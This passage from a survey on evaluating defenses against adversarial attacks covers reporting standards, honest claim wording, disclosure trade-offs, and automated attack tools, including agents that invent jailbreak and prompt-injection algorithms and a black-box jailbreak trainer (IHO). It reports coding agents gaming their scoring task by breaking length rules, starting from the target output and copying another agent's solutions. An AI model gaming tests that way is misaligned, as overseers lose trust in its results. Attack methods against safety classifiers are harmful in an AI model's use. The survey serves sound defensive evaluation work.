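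Here $s_{i,c}$ is the score on case $i$ of cluster $c$, and $\bar s$ is the average over all cases. Within a cluster, the differences from the average add up when cases tend to succeed or fail together, and partly cancel when they don't. If the 200 email cases came from only 20 user tasks with ten injections each, and all ten injections for a task always had the same outcome, the standard error of the 55% would be 11 points instead of 3.5. Real corrections can be nearly as large. Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

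Bowyer and colleagues found that even the corrected formula gives intervals that are too narrow when there is little data, and they prefer a Bayesian model of the clusters. A simpler precaution is to state the number of independent tasks beside the number of cases.

### What the report must contain

Readers can check a claim only if they know what the tester did. The table lists what they need.

| What to report | Why readers need it |
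|---|---|
| Threat model | To know which attacks would refute the claim |
| Exact versions of the model and defense | To tell whether the results apply to the system they use |
| Each attack's objective | To see whether it targeted the defense's mechanism |
| Each attack's access, settings and budget | To rerun it and judge how carefully the tester tuned it |
| Attacks that failed or that the tester abandoned | To see what the tester tried and avoid repeating it |
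| The outcome of every attack on every case | To compute the combined total and the overlaps |
| Performance on ordinary inputs | To rule out a defense that blocks everything |
| The judge and how people checked it | To know how far to trust the success rates |
| Code and access to the model | To find mistakes that the text doesn't reveal |

Much of this comes from the 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues. They included each item because they knew of several flawed evaluations that it would have corrected. But the first item is a warning not to follow the list mindlessly. They note that some of the strongest defenses of the time, including adversarial training, didn't satisfy every item, and they expect a tester who works through the list without thinking about the specific defense to do more harm than good.

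They also advise against a huge table of similar attacks that nobody adapted to the defense. A short table of different, carefully tuned attacks is better evidence. The report should explain how the tester chose each setting, to help readers see how much work went into adapting the attack. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of language-model evaluation, adds that testers should fix the number of attempts before the test so that they can't pick the number that looks best afterward.

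Missing results need a rule as well. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested layered safeguards, the model that graded the responses refused to grade 240 of 8,003. Counting those refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the measured attack success rate by 7 to 9 points for each defense. *PACE* (2026), which tests a defense for agents that use tools, reports timeouts and software crashes as a separate failure rate and leaves a result out of the main table if that rate exceeds 5%.

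The report should name the judge because another judge might have reversed the result. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared judges on Llama 2 and Llama 3 responses to GCG attacks. One judge gave success rates of 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, and another gave 3.5% and 7.7%. Human labels showed little difference between the models.

Publishing the cases lets readers check whether the cases test what the claim is about. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten requests that a published study had used as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged that answering would clearly break the rules in only one case, with seven borderline and two clearly allowed.

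Ulurmak and Kurban propose that every defense report include a joint outcome table, which lists the attack results alongside the defense's drawbacks and the test conditions. The table for the email assistant might look like this, again with invented figures.

| | Without the screen | With the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Cases lost to at least one attack | 180 of 200 | 110 of 200 |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 170 of 200 | 164 of 200 |
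| Ordinary emails wrongly blocked | None | 20 of 1,000 |
| Attacks | Three, adapted to the assistant | Three, adapted to the assistant and screen |
| Attempts per case | 100 for each attack | 100 for each attack |
| Judge | Program that checks the assistant's actions | The same |
| Agreement with people | 98 of 100 outcomes | 97 of 100 outcomes |
| Added delay per email | None | 0.4 seconds |
| Versions | Assistant 3.1 | Assistant 3.1, screen 1.2 |

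The separate rows for completed tasks and blocked emails matter because a defense can make a model worse at ordinary work without making it refuse. *SoK* tested a defense that translates each prompt into another language and back. It raised the models' refusal rates by only 2.6 to 4.2 points but lowered their scores on an instruction-following test by 39 to 60 points.

Failed attacks and the overlap between successful ones don't fit in the joint table, so they should go in an appendix or a data file with one line per case.

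### Wording the claim

A company might summarize the invented results like this:

> Our screen stops at least 70% of prompt injections, even from adaptive attackers.

The 70% comes from attack A alone, and the combined figure is 45%. "At least" should be "at most", since testing with attacks can only give an upper limit on the protection. The figure for the screen also wrongly includes the 20 cases that the assistant resisted by itself. And "prompt injections" covers far more than three attacks on 200 email tasks.

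A defensible version is longer:

> With screen 1.2, assistant 3.1 carried out the attacker's instruction in 110 of 200 email tasks (55%, 95% interval 48–62%) under at least one of three adaptive attacks. The attackers had full knowledge of the screen, could write one incoming email, and had up to 100 attempts per attack on each task. Without the screen, three attacks with the same limits succeeded on 180 tasks. The screen wrongly blocked 2% of ordinary emails. Other attacks may succeed on more tasks.

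This version still supports buying the screen, because lost cases fell from 180 to 110. It also gives critics enough detail to refute it. For example, if a fourth attack within the same limits broke another 40 tasks, that would show that 55% was too low.

If all three attacks had failed every time, the evaluators could claim that none of them succeeded on 200 tasks, and that their combined success rate on similar tasks is probably below 1.5%. They could not claim that the screen is secure, or that an attacker has less than a 1.5% chance of success.

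Claims that one defense is better than another need more care. In 2018 Carlini wrote that the most common comparison in the literature was between a new defense's result under old, fixed attacks and an earlier defense's result under adaptive ones. A defense that scores 90% under fixed attacks may be no better than one that scores 10% under adaptive attacks. Carlini and colleagues add that if a later attack has lowered an earlier defense's accuracy from 99% to 80%, it is fair to compare a new defense with the 80% figure.

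Per-case results make a fair comparison more precise. Suppose a rival screen loses 95 of the same 200 cases to three attacks adapted to it. If the tester treats the results as two separate samples, the 7.5-point gap has a standard error of 5 points, so it could easily be due to chance. But suppose the rival held on 25 cases that the original screen lost, and lost 10 that the original held. If the screens were equally good, a split at least that uneven among those 35 cases would happen only about 1.7% of the time. The gap is therefore probably not due to chance, though the rival might have done better because its testers built weaker attacks.

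### Publishing the attacks

Carlini and colleagues strongly favor releasing the defense's code, the trained model and the code for any new attack. They treat the code as the definitive description of a defense, since a short paper can't specify every detail. They also want a single command that runs the whole defense on one input. Checking a defense without released code is slow, and they recall that the team that examined the 2018 conference defenses spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. The released model should be the one that produced the published results, because another copy may behave differently.

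Published code has exposed errors that were not visible in the papers' text, such as the replaced gradient in SABRE's evaluation. Attack papers need checking too. The first attack on "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" changed images by more than the allowed amount. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their study of success rates because the records from earlier work weren't detailed enough to reanalyze.

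The case for withholding some details of an attack is stronger for language models than for image classifiers. A criminal has little use for an adversarial photograph of a dog that fools a research classifier. But anyone can copy an injection that makes a popular email assistant forward private files, and use it without understanding the defense. Fixing the assistant may take weeks, and companies that run their own copies of a model may never install the fix.

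Publishing the prompts can also spoil the test, because developers may train on them, and the next version will then resist those prompts whether or not it resists new ones. Ulurmak and Kurban describe the same trade-off for benchmarks in general. Keeping test items private makes outside checking harder, but it limits leaks and can keep the items useful for longer.

Those who favor release can answer that secrecy protects less than it seems to. Skilled attackers often find the same weaknesses, and an evaluation that follows Kerckhoffs's principle already assumes they know how the defense works. Withholding the finished prompts achieves little if the report includes code that can regenerate them in an afternoon. If a company keeps its attacks secret, readers also have to trust that it tried hard to break its own product.

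Publishing the threat model, versions, budgets, judge checks and ordinary performance carries little risk of misuse. The report can also list the outcome of every attack on every case, identifying cases by number instead of printing the prompts. These outcomes are enough for readers to recompute the combined total, the overlaps and the confidence limits. Only the working prompts and the attack code need a separate decision about whether to publish them.

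For an image classifier or a research model that nobody relies on, the tester should normally release both. For a product in use, the tester can tell the developer first, agree on a publication date, and meanwhile give the full attacks to outside reviewers who can rerun them. The reviewers need access to a frozen copy of the defended model, because a failed rerun on an updated model doesn't show whether the original result was right. If nobody outside the developer's company has seen the attacks, the tester should say so in the report, beside the success rate.

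## Who should build the attacks: authors, outsiders or automated agents

The people who propose a defense are usually the first to test it. They know best which component it relies on, but they also have the most to lose if an attack on that component works, because it can keep a research group from publishing its paper or delay a company's product. A failed attack is good news for them, so they have little reason to ask why it failed. Reviewers who rerun a company's attacks can confirm its numbers, but not whether somebody else would have built stronger attacks.

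Testing one's own defense can bias the results even when everyone is honest. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses, and the researchers who proposed most of them had already run their own adaptive attacks.

### Three kinds of tester

| Who attacks | Knowledge of the defense | Cost | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The defense's authors | Complete, including doubts they never published | Lowest, because the code already runs for them | None |
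| An outside research team | Whatever the paper and code reveal | Hours or days per defense, plus the time to get the code running | High, though successful attacks are easier to publish |
| An open competition | Often only the system's responses | Prizes, hosting and checking the entries | High, though the organizer picks the tasks and rules |

Outsiders who want to attack a defense often can't get its code to run. For *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark of AI agents, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) found 211 suitable papers on image defenses with public code, but got the code from only 46 to work. The rest failed mostly because of outdated software libraries and missing instructions. They also note that researchers rarely consider breaking a single defense worth publishing, so attack papers tend to break many at once. An obscure defense may therefore never face an outside attack.

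A company can also block outsiders from testing its models. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) had an OpenAI research grant that gave them access for this kind of testing, but OpenAI suspended their account during the preliminary experiments for *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*. They then avoided Anthropic's models for similar reasons and tested a cheaper Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash.

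Outsiders are biased too, because an attack paper needs an attack that works. They can overlook errors in their favor, as happened with the first attack on "Ensemble Everything Everywhere". Tramèr and colleagues guarded against such errors by contacting the people who proposed the defenses before publication and offering them the attack code or the adversarial examples.

Competitions bring in far more people and ideas. In the one that Nasr and colleagues ran, at least one competitor succeeded on each scenario that the automated search had also tried. But competitors concentrate on the targets that earn them points, so a defense may look strong only because few of them attacked it.

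### What outsiders found in graph defenses

A graph neural network classifies items using both their features and their links to other items. For example, it might sort research papers into topics by their words and citations. An attacker can mislead it by adding or deleting links. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2022), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, sorted 49 published defenses by how they work. The researchers who proposed these defenses had tested almost none of them with adaptive attacks. The team chose seven, usually the most cited of each type, before running any experiments, and built custom attacks for each.

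The team scored each network by its accuracy over a range of attack budgets. For attacks that aim to lower overall accuracy, a score of 0 means the network did no better than a classifier that ignores the links, and 1 means perfect accuracy. The custom attacks lowered robustness scores by an average of 40% compared with attacks built for an undefended network. Almost half of the defenses did worse than no defense, even though the team had first retuned each one to make it more robust.

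A first working attack took about half an hour for a defense that deletes links between dissimilar items, and three days for SVD-GCN, which replaces the full table of links with a simplified version that keeps only its main patterns. Ordinary attacks on SVD-GCN used up their allowed changes on links that the simplification removed, and the gradients through it were unstable. For the gradient computation only, the team replaced the simplification with a weight showing how well each possible link fit the main patterns, so the search favored links that would survive. Changing 5% of the links after training cut the network's accuracy to 9%.

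Mujkanovic and colleagues published the altered graphs from all their attacks as a quick first test for new defenses. If any of these graphs wipes out a defense's advantage, the defense isn't robust, and nobody has to design a new attack to show it.

Passing the test is much weaker evidence. The attack built for SVD-GCN brought its score down to 0.02, but on graphs altered after training to fool the other networks, SVD-GCN never scored below 0.25. That is above the 0.21 the undefended network scored under the strongest attack on it. The researchers say their collection can't replace a proper adaptive attack, and that the burden of proof lies with whoever proposes the defense.

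### Whether a program can adapt an attack

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Their main evidence was that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses. This is a good reason not to rely on one fixed attack, but it doesn't rule out a program that could choose a different attack for each defense.

A year later, Yao, Bielik and colleagues built such a program in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021). They had noticed that experts keep reusing the same parts: a search method with its settings, a loss function, and changes to the network that make its gradient usable. Their tool, A³, takes the defended network's code and searches for a good combination of these parts in four stages.

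1. It tries removing each layer that it can, or applying BPDA to it, and keeps the version that gives a standard attack the most success. The resulting images still have to fool the original network.
2. It tries 64 combinations of search method, settings and loss on 100 images, using the results so far to choose what to try next.
3. It reruns the best 16 on 200 images and the best four of those on 400, then keeps the winner.
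4. It sets aside the images that this attack breaks and repeats the search on the rest, until it has three attacks.

The last stage produces attacks that complement each other, because the tool picks each new attack for the images that the earlier ones missed.

Yao and colleagues compared A³ with AutoAttack, the standard set of four fixed attacks, on 24 defenses, adding BPDA to AutoAttack where needed. On ten defenses, A³ reduced robust accuracy by 3 to 51 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. On the others it did about as well, typically in half the time. On five leading adversarially trained classifiers, the two attacks' results differed by at most 0.08 points.

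In a more demanding test, Yao and colleagues compared A³ with three hand-designed attacks, each built for a different one of the 24 defenses. The figures are robust accuracy under each attack.

| Defense | AutoAttack | A³ | Attack designed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector by Stutz and colleagues | 77.6% | 39.5% | 31.6% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, adversarially trained | 5.4% | 2.3% | 0.16% |
| "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" | 6.3% | 3.1% | 0% |

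People did better in every row, though only slightly in the last two. The attack in the first row came from the defense's own proposers, who tested it far more severely than AutoAttack did. A³ beat them when it used eight attacks instead of three, which reduced that figure to 26.9%.

A³ benefited somewhat from hindsight, because Yao and colleagues chose its parts by studying how experts had broken earlier defenses, including some that A³ was tested on. They partly corrected for this on k-Winners-Take-All by withholding the search method that had already broken it. A³ also misses attacks that are too slow for its time limit. One defense that hides its gradients kept 63.6% accuracy at the usual limit and 17.7% when the researchers allowed 30 seconds per image.

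These results refute the broadest reading of the 2020 claim, because they show that a program can adapt an attack when its library contains the right parts. In Yao and colleagues' approach, people still had to invent new parts.

### Agents that read a defense's code

A language-model agent can read code and write its own, so it isn't restricted to a fixed library. AutoAdvExBench gives an agent a defense's code and 1,000 images to alter within the usual limits. It counts the defense as broken if accuracy falls below half its level on ordinary images. Of the 75 defenses, 51 come from research code and 24 from teachers who rewrote them as clean exercises.

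In the March 2025 version, the agent had to turn the defense into a program that takes an image and returns class probabilities, make that program differentiable, take one gradient step, and then run a full PGD attack. The best model on research code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 defenses, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11.

Some failures had little to do with security. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that version doesn't have. Other failures came at the step an expert would consider most important. When a defense obscured its gradients so that PGD moved in useless directions, the agent never found a correct fix. In one case it got past a non-differentiable step by making up a gradient that was just the sum of the pixels.

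These agents did no better, and sometimes worse, when given the paper that described the defense. Even a published paper explaining how to break the defense didn't significantly raise their success rate.

Scores rose quickly, and in the July version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research defenses and several agents together broke 37%. On the exercises, they broke 79% and 87% respectively. These results are well over a year old, and coding agents have improved greatly since, so 37% is best read as a minimum for what agents can do today.

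### Claudini

In *Claudini* (2026), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues had coding agents invent attack algorithms. The agents didn't write jailbreaks themselves. They wrote programs that, like GCG, search for a string of tokens $\mathbf{x}$ that makes a model produce a chosen output $t_1,\dots,t_T$. The measure of progress was

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x})=-\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p\big(t_i \mid \text{prompt},\,\mathbf{x},\,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}\big)$$

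which is zero when the model is certain to produce the whole output.

Each agent received the working code and results of 33 published attacks, a program that scored new attacks under a fixed computing budget, and access to graphics cards. Its standing instruction was to study the earlier attempts, write a better algorithm, test it, record what it learned and start again. The main agent was Claude Opus 4.6, which ran on a $200 subscription and used five graphics cards in parallel.

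One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that judges whether messages are safe. The researchers chose the output that the attacks had to produce, which skips the model's reasoning and declares the message safe. The agent developed its algorithms on a single harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others. The best published attack succeeded on 48% of these, while the agent's best algorithms from two separate runs succeeded on 75% and 80%. According to Panfilov and colleagues' conference abstract, an earlier version of the paper reported no more than 10% for published attacks and 40% for the agent's.

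The other target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. This time the agents developed their attacks without access to the target, by trying to make three unrelated models output random ten-token sequences. Their best algorithms then succeeded on all 50 injection tests against the target, compared with 82% for the best published attack after automatic tuning.

Both comparisons have limitations. For the safeguard, *Claudini* lists no tuned versions of the published attacks. The researchers had also removed parts of those attacks that were specific to jailbreaking, so the 48% may be too low. On Meta-SecAlign, the algorithms fed tokens to the model directly. Some of the winning sequences may turn into different tokens when sent as text, so an attacker limited to text might not reach 100%. The best algorithm also wasn't the best on every task. A tuned version of plain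 GCG did better at forcing random tokens on Llama 2 7B.

Panfilov and colleagues found that the agents made most of their improvements by combining parts of published attacks and adjusting the settings. The algorithm with the lowest training loss was one of 46 variants that differed only in their settings. New ideas were rare, and most were ways to escape when the search got stuck. Claude did much worse when it started with only GCG and internet access, reaching a best loss of 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the whole library.

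The agents also gamed the test. After about 95 versions in one safeguard run, Claude ran out of real improvements. It began using longer strings than the rules allowed, searching for lucky random starting points, and starting each search from the previous winner. The training loss fell from about 1.2 to 0.03, but the gain didn't carry over to new requests. GPT-5.5 found within eight attempts that it could start the search from the target output. In another run, it looked up the solutions of a Claude agent running on the same machines. Anyone who uses agents this way needs test cases the agents can't see and a person to read the winning code.

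### What automation covers so far

Automated agents now do much of the tedious work that once limited testers. They tune settings, combine known methods, try hundreds of variants and keep going after a person would have given up. Panfilov and colleagues argue that any new defense should at least withstand attacks by such agents. This seems reasonable for defenses with open weights, because the attacks take modest resources to run and a defense that fails against recombined old attacks is weak.

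They also say that these agents automate the principle of tailoring an attack to the defense. Their experiments support this less well. The algorithms that beat Meta-SecAlign were developed on unrelated models and an unrelated task, so they were stronger general attacks rather than tailored ones. For the safeguard, people picked the output that would defeat it, the step that requires understanding how it works, and the agent only improved the search for that output.

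A³ comes closer in one respect, because it tries every layer and can find the one that hides the gradient, though this search doesn't show why that layer matters. The AutoAdvExBench scores are harder to interpret. Once the code is differentiable, ordinary PGD breaks any defense that provides no protection, so a count of broken defenses doesn't show how many required the agent to find a hidden weakness.

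None of these studies documents an agent reading an unfamiliar defense, working out what it depends on and designing a new objective to defeat it. The way the agents cheated in Claudini suggests that they may soon be able to. GPT-5.5 spotted a structural flaw in the scoring task without being told about it, and finding a flaw in a defense takes much the same skill. For now, it makes sense for a person to write the objective for the mechanism-targeted attack and for an agent to optimize it.

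### A proposed standard test for jailbreaks

Limbach and colleagues want an equivalent for language models of AutoAttack, a strong attack that anyone can run on any image classifier defense. They say it should be cheap to run, need only black-box access, carry over to new models and requests, produce seriously harmful answers, take little manual work, and adjust itself to the target.

Their method, Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), trains an attacking model against the defended system. The attacker is a diffusion language model, which fills in blanks anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. It writes many short prompts for each harmful request, the target answers them, and the StrongReject judge scores the answers from 0 to 1. IHO then pairs prompts that led to high scores, $p^+$, with prompts that led to low ones, $p^-$, and trains the attacker to minimize

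$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(p^+)}{\pi_{0}(p^+)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(p^-)}{\pi_{0}(p^-)}\right]\right)$$

averaged over the pairs. Here $\pi_\theta(p)$ is the probability that the attacker writes prompt $p$, $\pi_0(p)$ is that probability before training, $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the attacker near its starting point. With $\beta=1$, the loss starts at 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good prompt and halves that of the bad one, the loss falls to 0.22. The improved attacker then writes new prompts, and the cycle repeats. Nothing in it needs the target's gradients, so it works on a system with filters around the model.

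Limbach and colleagues trained on 60 harmful requests and tested on 40 others, with up to 512 attempts per request. The middle column gives the most successful of seven earlier attacks on each target.

| Target | Best earlier attack | IHO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88% | 97% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72% | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers | 25% | 72% |
| The same with a separate detector | 20% | 57% |
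| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 38% | 45% |
| Llama 3 8B with continuous adversarial training | 45% | 53% |

The gains on the two Circuit Breakers systems are large, but those in the other rows amount to three or four requests out of 40 and could be chance. IHO succeeded on 85% of requests within 128 attempts against GLM-5.3-Flash, which its provider protects with a content filter, compared with 27.5% for the better of two earlier attacks. An attacker trained only on a Qwen model succeeded on 92.5% of requests against GLM. The researchers suspect that the weaker Qwen model gave it more successes to learn from.

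IHO trains on the judge's scores, so it may partly learn to fool the judge. One of the researchers checked a sample of responses without knowing which attack or defense had produced them. The judge had overstated success rates by up to 213%, but IHO remained well ahead after correction.

Limbach and colleagues call IHO "adapting" and reserve "adaptive" for attacks designed for a particular defense. IHO learns from a defense's responses but uses no information about how the defense works, so it shouldn't count as the mechanism-targeted attack. Its success rate also isn't an upper limit on what attackers can achieve. The reinforcement-learning attack by Nasr and colleagues succeeded in every test of Circuit Breakers, compared with 72% for IHO, though the tests used different requests and judges.

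### How a standard attack loses its value

A standard attack is most informative about defenses whose developers had never run it. Once everyone uses it, developers start designing against it, some deliberately, by training on its outputs. Yao and colleagues describe a milder form of this in image classifiers, where adversarial training normally uses the cross-entropy loss. This can make a classifier resistant to attacks that use the same loss without protecting it from others. When A³ searched over loss functions, it selected cross-entropy less often than two alternatives.

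Developers can also fit a defense to the test without training on it, by choosing the version that scores best. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a filter that does nothing, and the standard attack's true success rate is 70% against all of them. On 100 requests, chance alone moves each measured rate by about 4.6 points, so the lowest of the 20 will typically be around 61%. If the team publishes that version, the filter appears to lower the attack's success rate by 9 points.

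IHO should stay useful longer than a fixed list of prompts, since it can retrain against every new target. But its prompts are always short and come from the same starting model, and the same judge scores the answers. A developer could train a filter to recognize that model's style. A defense could also return answers that the judge always scores near zero, which would leave IHO with no high-scoring prompts to learn from. Both would lower the measured success rate without stopping an attacker who writes differently.

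Updating an attack helps only until developers have run the new version often enough to fit their defenses to it too. Developers who ran a standard attack during design should say so and report how many versions of the defense they used it to compare. The final test needs at least one attack that the developers didn't have while building the defense, preferably from an outsider who has the full code and stands to gain from breaking the defense.
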